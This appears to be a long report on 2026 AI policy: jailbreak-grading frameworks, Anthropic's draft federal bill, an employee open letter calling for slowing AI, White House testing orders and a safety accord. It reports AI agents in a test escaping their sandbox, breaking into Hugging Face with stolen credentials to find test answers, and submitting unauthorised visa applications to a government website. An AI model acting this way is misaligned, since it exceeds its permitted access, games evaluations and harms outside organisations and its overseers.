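In November the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body Anthropic helped found, released version 1.0 of a very similar framework. It scores jailbreaks from zero to three on each of four criteria, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Capability gain again matters most and limits how high or low the overall rating can go. A zero means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools and the developer should handle it through its normal policies.

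The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Kumari, in *Explained*, said the framework aims to give developers a common method for finding the weaknesses that most need attention. It may also help officials, but the Commerce Department does not have to consult a rating before issuing another order.

### What Anthropic promised the government

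When the controls ended, Anthropic also promised to do more testing and research with the US government:

- **Early access:** Government testers will get expanded access before release to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them.
- **Staff:** Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the testers. The company will also set up dedicated teams for research priorities it shares with the government, and make its safety and red-teaming experts available.
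- **Computing power:** The company will provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
- **Information:** It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and misuse, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and show them its threat reports before publication.

Anthropic said these commitments combined existing work with new proposals. It had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and had spent the previous ten weeks helping with an executive order on advanced AI, which Trump signed on 2 June. The export order therefore can't have prompted all of the commitments, though it gave Anthropic a strong reason to expand them. Bove pointed out that the company was also preparing to list its shares and investors would worry if the government could switch off its products at any time.

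Anthropic didn't say how many staff or how much computing power it would commit, so outsiders can't tell how much other safety work these promises will displace. In the month before Fable 5 launched, the company had already transferred employees from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards. The new teams will work partly on the government's priorities, which in June meant cyber attacks. If Anthropic staffs them from the same pool of researchers, it will have fewer people to study problems that officials haven't asked about.

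## Company staff and executives ask for government limits

On 28 July 2026, four weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to prepare a way to slow AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

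The signatories wanted the government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors and may progress faster than anyone can understand or control. They wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

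A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed an attack by its own models. GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model were taking a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment. OpenAI had made Sol less likely to refuse requests during the test, which is standard practice. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and used it to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face's production systems, looking for the answers to the test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to the test. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) named a second victim, Modal Labs. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model,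 and METR later investigated the incident.

### Who signed

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Two days later it had 1,293. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) called the signatories "verified" but didn't explain how anyone had checked them.

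Almost half of the signatures came from Anthropic employees. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz relayed a comparison of signature counts with LinkedIn headcounts. By that count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. About 60 Meta employees also signed, and Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

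The share of signatories from safety teams is unknown because many gave no job title or only "Member of Technical Staff", which could mean almost any kind of engineering or research. Senior safety staff signed, including Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to "sprint" every few months to prevent new risks and will eventually hit a problem that needs more time.

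People outside the safety teams also signed the letter, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Another signer was Nicholas Joseph, who leads Anthropic's work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

The modest request helped attract such a broad group. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, thinks companies must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks a slowdown could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would prefer a planned one to one improvised in a crisis. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, complained that the wording understated the danger.

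OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter after it appeared. OpenAI said that AI might one day advance so fast that the world would need to pace it, and offered to help with work led by the US government. Meta was divided. Its chief scientist signed the letter on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg said rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

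The same article reported two objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signatories had asked for an international effort, which partly answered him, but the Trump administration had argued that international AI governance would hobble the United States against China. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the chief executives who signed, "It is their company. They could just stop." Experts told Nolan that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. Four months later, Anthropic nevertheless announced a delay of its own.

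### Essays, evaluators and a president who disagreed

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further than the letter. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI progress had to slow enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, coordinate their pace with each other, and seek cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to letting evaluators in, regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

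Both companies have begun to keep this promise. OpenAI named its four outside organisations in November. Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. The public could hardly have learned this without an evaluator having inside access. But the companies invited the evaluators, and a voluntary promise gives an evaluator no power to stop a project.

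Within two days of the essay, President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, although he signed a voluntary accord with AI companies at the end of September.

### The statements of 30 November

Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could block dangerous ones. Outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" inside each company, much as bank supervisors work alongside bank staff. The law would also limit recursive self-improvement and stop companies from training or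 deploying models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

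The delay is narrower than a pause in development. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that the company had also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse. But the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* pointed out that it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier that month. The evidence for the delay is Amodei's own statement. The delay will be tested in January, when he has to decide whether Anthropic's progress is good enough.

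Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were still moving, so reports that it reassigned 100 technical staff are slightly inaccurate. Together they may make up 2% or 3% of the company's workforce, based on its July headcount on LinkedIn, but a larger share of its engineers. The company also said it had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal.

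The third measure is a 14-day wait after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic can use the model for safety work but not for research on its successors' capabilities. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed Reuters' observation that Anthropic's own wait is far shorter.

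Anthropic's release dates roughly illustrate the difference between a 14-day and a 90-day wait. It released Mythos 5 on 9 June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks later. A 14-day wait would have kept Mythos 5 out of this research for about a sixth of that time, and a 90-day wait for all of it. Anthropic could have continued using the previous model during either wait, so the cycle would have slowed but not stopped.

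A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing a flexible cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, describes a system of levels. Before moving to the next level, a company would have to show that it had reliable protections against that level's risks. The first check would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing.

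OpenAI wants to measure a model's intelligence partly by its perplexity, a score for how well it predicts the next piece of a text, where lower is better. It promised to publish the results regularly. Pachocki admitted that companies calculate the score differently, which makes it hard to compare their models. This is a serious problem for a cap meant to apply to everyone. Altman and Brockman, unlike Amodei, didn't say what the government should do or what would happen to a company that exceeded the cap.

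### Whether the letter caused the slowdown

Apart from the two endorsements, there is little sign that the letter changed what the companies did. Two days after the letter appeared, Axios reported Altman saying that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. In early June, nearly two months before the letter, Anthropic had called for an option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

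Amodei's signature makes the letter's influence at Anthropic even harder to judge, because his reasons for signing it in July may also have led him to delay a model in November. The letter also asked for government tools, while the delay was one company's decision. In the four months between the letter and the delay, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, METR measured the company's acceleration, and Anthropic listed its shares.

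Commercial motives don't clearly explain the delay either. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, and Semafor's Reed Albergotti argued that slowing down suits AI companies because each new model costs far more than the last. But nobody could have been sure beforehand that the shares would rise, and the delay gave Anthropic's close competitors more time. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the equipment that new models require, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down.

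More likely, the letter made a slowdown easier to discuss. More than a thousand people at competing companies had publicly agreed that one might become necessary. Several noted that competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, an obstacle that only the government can remove. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

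In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill in Congress, and the company confirmed it. The draft would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would examine the companies and their models. A company could pay its evaluator directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

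The government would find it hard to stop a model under this bill. If an evaluator found that an unreleased model could escape its test environment and attack hospitals, and considered the danger imminent, it would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department couldn't order the company to stop. Only the Commerce Secretary could seek a halt, by personally approving a detailed case and taking it to the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

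There the government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or severely injured. The danger would have to come from a cyber attack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and criticised the draft, reported that the government must also explain how and when the model could cause the harm, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would decide the case from scratch, without deferring to the department. A halt would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again.

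The Hugging Face attack would probably not have met this standard, because the damage was far below $1 billion and nobody was hurt. The government would have had to convince the judge that a much worse attack was about to happen. Wiblin also doubted that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly count as "present or impending" harm under the draft.

The bill would bar other federal agencies from independently halting a model, but Wiblin and Anthropic say the government would keep its export controls. The bill would therefore give Anthropic little protection against a repeat of the June order.

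States would lose the power to require public disclosure of safety plans and tests, independent evaluations and incident reports. Wiblin says this would undo most of the main AI safety laws in California, Illinois and New York. The draft also lists the power to halt, by statute, regulation or court order, a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It doesn't connect this item to the clause that overrides state law, so as written the states would keep that power. Wiblin thinks Anthropic probably meant to take it away, since the item otherwise has no purpose.

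Anthropic had taken a different position in June. It wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that overriding state law should be "surgical" and that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. The draft would fit that position only if its federal standard counts as strong.

### The letter to Newsom and the bills in Congress

Anthropic told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in a letter on 15 October that the government should be able to ask a court to block a model when a review finds a "serious risk", according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The company was responding to a panel of experts that Newsom had set up in September to propose safety requirements. "Serious risk" sounds like a much lower standard than imminent mass casualties, although a letter of recommendations doesn't have to define its terms as a bill does.

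The letter opposed requiring developers to build "kill switches" that shut down an entire model when the company loses control of it. Anthropic prefers narrower measures, such as disabling one AI agent or cutting off one customer, and says they would be more effective. They might be if the problem is a single agent, but they would help less if every copy of a model had the same dangerous flaw.

Members of Congress have proposed giving officials more direct powers than Anthropic did.

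| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what ground |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., if the Commerce Secretary asks | Imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Anthropic's letter to Newsom | A court, if the government asks | A review finds a "serious risk" |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | The federal government | The model is dangerous to deploy |
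| Proposal debated by senators in September | The federal government, though the company could challenge the decision in court | Officials deem the model unsafe |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | US officials, by ordering the company to shut it down | The model puts human life or the economy at risk |

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* also mentions a draft by Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz on catastrophic risks. Reuters reported in late October that lawmakers had not advanced the senators' September proposal before their election break.

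The proposals differ mainly in who has to persuade a court. The senators would let officials block a model until the company convinces a court to release it, while Anthropic's proposal would keep the model in use until officials convince a court to stop it. The senators' approach is safer if the danger is real, but Anthropic's protects a company from officials who are wrong or vindictive.

### The criticism and Anthropic's defence

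Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Wiblin was much harsher. He accepted that Anthropic had good reason to fear giving the Trump administration broad discretion after the disputes of February and June, but argued that the company could have left states their powers, or let state attorneys general petition the same court, so that one federal official couldn't prevent a halt by failing to act. Letting attorneys general petition would meet Anthropic's concern about abuse, since a judge would still have to agree.

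Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said it was discussion text that turned the company's published framework into legal language for a few congressional offices. He said the thresholds came from California law, and that states could still protect children and whistleblowers and hold companies liable under common law. He argued that the power to halt a model is so large that it needs a meaningful standard of proof, but that the standard can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

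Cimino compared the proposal to emergency powers over workplace safety and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that a court can issue a temporary order under the workplace safety law without first notifying the employer, and that an irreversible AI disaster calls for at least as much speed. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. The June order shows the danger of this approach, because officials cut off a widely used product before they settled how serious the jailbreak was. Mowshowitz recommended a formal process with a quick hearing, which would reduce this danger.

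Mowshowitz overstated his case on thresholds when he said an incident like the Hugging Face one would trigger nothing under the draft. Cimino said the draft requires a company to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The draft also lets a court halt a company's internal use of a model, which Mowshowitz called a big improvement.

Anthropic promised to revise the clauses on state law. Cimino said the new version would make clear that states have an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model. The second role would let states impose the kind of requirement Anthropic had opposed in its letter to Newsom. Wiblin noted that the promise didn't cover states halting a model themselves.

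Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, and attributed the problem to communication. In his November essay, he wrote that federal rules should be a minimum and that states should be free to pass stricter ones. If Anthropic rewrites the bill to match, states would keep the powers that the October draft would have removed.

### What safety staff had to do with the bill

No public account describes Anthropic's safety staff helping to write the bill or objecting to it. Cimino mentioned only his own team's work and its talks with congressional offices. Wiblin complained that Anthropic's private promotion of the draft made it hard for people inside or outside the company to object, and he urged its employees to speak up. Some may have done so internally.

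The staff's main public request seems to have had little influence on the October draft. Hundreds of Anthropic employees signed a letter in July asking for tools to pace AI development, yet the draft had no mechanism for slowing the whole industry. Cimino said Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy language. The five principles in November included two mechanisms for slowing the industry, which brought the chief executive's position closer to the letter than his lobbyists' bill was.

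### The charge that the rules favour large companies

Critics often accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape its rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks, who later defended the export order, made this accusation in 2025. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, said that under the November proposals, companies able to afford "armies of lawyers" would write the rules and then shut others out. He added that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

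The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, arguing that capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and most of them distrust the industry. His argument applies to Amodei's essays, which anyone can read and criticize, but less well to the draft bill, which Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices and which became public only through a leak.

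The draft would help the large companies already building the most powerful models, mainly by protecting them from the government. It would replace several state laws with one federal standard and make a halt hard to obtain. The November proposals would place heavier burdens on the same companies, including a wait of up to 90 days. Some critics think those burdens are too light. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

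Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most start-ups. He doesn't say how much computing power or capability would bring a company under the rules, and would leave that to the regulator. The regulator's threshold would determine whether a growing competitor, or a developer that gives its models away, bears the same costs as Anthropic.

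## The White House accord and the government's own evaluators

Congress has argued over who should be able to stop a dangerous model, but it has passed no law for directing AI companies' safety work. The White House has instead directed that work through an executive order, a voluntary accord and requests. The government already had a centre for testing AI models, but the administration gave most of the new authority to security officials.

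### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The institute tested models that companies volunteered and ran a research consortium with universities, non-profits and AI companies. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent the consortium's members a revised agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In his "woke AI" order four months later, Trump made the same complaint about bias.

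The new wording probably had little direct effect on company safety work, because it couldn't stop companies from testing their own models. But researchers who wanted to keep working with the institute could see which topics had fallen out of favour.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. It kept testing models before release and publishing its findings, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with it.

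The most damaging interventions came in 2026. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* described them, citing people familiar with the matter. In April, the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. In May, White House officials made the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In June, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and others told it to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order.

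White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the whole administration was working closely together. She said Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

OpenAI lobbied officials to preserve CAISI's power. This was partly in its own interest, because it already knew the centre's testers, and security officials might be quicker than they were to delay a release. White House adviser David Sacks worried that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the industry.

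The halt has outlasted its stated reason. In early August, agencies finished the last step that the order required, but the centre was still not publishing in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials also told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. By then the administration had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The successor to the director forced out in April had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

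The White House didn't answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI. It said Trump had set up a new task force, had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued US leadership.

Critics fear that officials could now alter the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. A testing body this small would benefit from a powerful patron, but its public reports allowed other researchers to check its work. The public knows CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards, for instance, only from a summary by Anthropic, the company it was testing.

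### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, ten days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In the earlier draft, the government asked companies for access to their models 90 days before release. It shortened that to 30 days in the signed version, Hickok noted.

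Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the order gave agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop a secret set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision on which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The Commerce Secretary helps design the process through the director of NIST, according to Wilson Sonsini, so NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a say in the rules but doesn't decide which models they cover.

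A company finishing a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws can ask officials whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can let the government use it for up to 30 days before anyone else. The company and the officials then choose "trusted partners", such as a utility or a bank, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The 30-day period ends when those partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

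Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a company can decline to hand over its model but can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. Officials tell developers the result only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that "being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all".

Within days of the signing, OpenAI promised to take part, and Sam Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Anthropic called it "an important step". Hickok asked why companies would welcome an order that can't compel them, and suggested that one reason was that the framework's terms did not exist yet. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House later discussed those terms with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave both companies a chance to influence them.

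### What happens after a bad result

The White House said at the start of August that the review framework was ready, but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. *White House finalizes AI security testing framework*, from Herald Business, reported that an official also declined to say which measurements the testers would use or how they would report results. Neither the government nor a company has to publish a result or say that a review took place.

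The government's actions in June suggest that, in practice, a company isn't free to release its model regardless of what the testers find, even though the order states that it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials removed Fable 5 from the market with export controls, and two weeks later they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Altman called the limit "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

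The think tank argues that these steps amount to licensing, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and could hardly treat the request as optional. That argument is persuasive about June, but officials handled both cases without agreed rules, before the framework was ready, so the cases may not show how the finished process works. OpenAI has since submitted Astra, its next flagship model, and Altman called that review "productive". He also spoke of working closely with the safety institutes in the United States and Britain, which suggests that CAISI still had some part in the review.

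De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepted that a security review before release is reasonable and asked what would make it fair. She wanted a published threshold, a fixed time limit after which the company may release the model, a short list of possible outcomes with written reasons, and a right to appeal. She pointed out that officials have long published the key lengths that trigger export rules on encryption while keeping their assessment methods secret. The government could similarly name the kinds of hacking ability that make a model "covered".

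Because the threshold is secret, safety staff can't prepare for the test. They might spend weeks strengthening safeguards that the government considers adequate, or miss a weakness that it considers serious.

Semafor's Reed Albergotti partly defended the secrecy. He thought there wasn't much to hide yet, because nobody can certify a language model as safe. In his view, the review mainly gives the government a head start on new abilities for cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. If he is right, the process serves intelligence agencies at least as much as safety, and the NSA might be keen to use a model that alarms a company's safety team.

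On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that some details should stay secret but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Protect Democracy, the non-profit behind the employees' amicus brief, sued for the records and received 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

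A month later, Conner still didn't know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). If it does, that might explain why Anthropic didn't let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before releasing it.

### The accord of 29 September

The accord is more public than the review framework, and it covers how companies govern themselves rather than how the government tests their models. Trump and the heads of six companies announced it at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Microsoft and Amazon also develop advanced models but did not sign.

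*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counted four layers of oversight. Judging by the deadlines that followed in December, these are technical controls on the models, an internal safety monitoring team, an outside auditor, and a board committee that reviews compliance.

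Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. For now, no agency can fine a company for breaking it, and by November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. A company that breaks it might still face action under consumer protection laws. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general were already using those laws to investigate OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and they could argue that a company misled customers if it announced safety measures and didn't carry them out.

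The accord also makes CAISSI's purpose less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing plays if the administration encourages companies to check themselves or hire outsiders. Government testers could at least provide a second opinion that the company isn't paying for. But as long as CAISSI can't publish, neither the public nor a board committee can easily compare its opinion with the auditor's.

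### The visa applications and the October directive

On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate his administration's AI policy. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge and gave the group 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Its members include Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic and OpenAI for the Pentagon. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice said the appointments showed that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He thought this would overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

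In its first action, taken within ten days, the task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and remedy it immediately, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic incident had prompted the instruction. Between May and August, agents that the company was testing had submitted 20 incomplete temporary visa applications through the department's website, according to a New York Times report relayed by MeriTalk (2026).

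Clayton said that officials "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent another such incident. Asked about AI products that hack websites, he said, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Developers therefore can't expect the administration to excuse them because an agent acted on its own.

Clayton said the administration's approach came from the accord rather than from any statute. He also said the task force was considering mandatory reporting, which would be largely unnecessary if the October directive already created a legal duty. The directive is best read as a strongly worded request to the whole industry. Because officials had used export controls four months earlier, they could expect companies to take it seriously.

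Little is publicly known about how the companies responded. They had few obvious reasons to object to reporting in principle, and Anthropic's draft bill would have required it for serious incidents. Acting "immediately" is harder, because safety staff may need weeks to find out why an agent misbehaved, and a hasty fix may only hide the problem.

The visa incident also shows a gap in the June order. The NSA's tests measure advanced hacking skills, but an agent doesn't need those to fill in a government form. A model could score well below the secret threshold and still send applications to a real website during what its developer thinks is a test.

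Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act. Older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An evaluator has to examine every step to notice that the agent also made a serious mistake along the way.

### The deadlines set on 3 December

Officials and the six companies met on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes much of the White House statement. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes one passage at greater length. The statement contains four commitments, though Sputnik leaves out the board review.

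| Deadline | What the White House statement says | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" | How much access the auditor gets, and whether anyone else sees the findings |
| 31 December 2026 | Companies will announce a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls that monitor their models' alignment | When the controls have to be working |
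| 31 January 2027 | Companies will have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" | Who decides what the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Companies "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What happens if the committee finds a breach |

The accord's wording is weaker than its dates suggest. The board review is only an aim, and the December deadline for technical controls is only for announcing a plan to build them. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which is what went wrong at Hugging Face.

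The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Companies have four weeks to hire an auditor, who may then have to work for a month before minimum standards exist. A good auditor could use that month to tell the company what the standards should contain, but a company could also choose an auditor who is unlikely to ask for much.

None of the deadlines had arrived by early December. Clayton's task force must send Trump its recommendations around the January deadline, so it will have little evidence of whether voluntary controls work when it decides whether to propose compulsory ones.

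### What the accord asks of safety staff, and who wrote it

Safety staff will probably do much of the work of joining the internal team, building the monitoring, explaining it to the auditor and writing the incident reports that Clayton wants. When the export controls ended, Anthropic promised to help government testers, and some of its safety staff may have to do that too.

The accord adds least at companies that already had such arrangements. OpenAI has a board safety committee and a monitoring system, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had already let in embedded evaluators. If those evaluators count as external auditors, the two companies could meet the deadline for external auditors without hiring anyone. The accord could change more at xAI, which had a tiny safety team in 2025, because this commitment requires a team, unlike the orders about Grok's images.

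Under the statement, the internal team monitors safety. The statement doesn't mention any power to delay a release or stop a training run, or whom the team reports to. A team that answers to the executive in charge of a launch could meet the deadline and still have very little influence. Access to the independent board committee would help, since directors can ask management why it overruled a warning.

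According to MeriTalk, the accord came out of a meeting between Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and AI executives. No public account describes safety staff or civil society groups helping to write it. The executives may have brought some of these groups' ideas to the meeting. Dario Amodei had called for outside evaluators inside AI companies 17 days earlier, and Altman had agreed. The reported commitments don't include the main request in the employees' July letter, which was for tools to slow AI development.

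## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The White House accord and the EU code both rely on outside evaluators, who get much of their information from a company's employees. On 1 October 2026, two days after signing the accord, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni say the company objected to how they dealt with outside safety groups. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information.

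### What METR could see and publish

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator, when it investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use.

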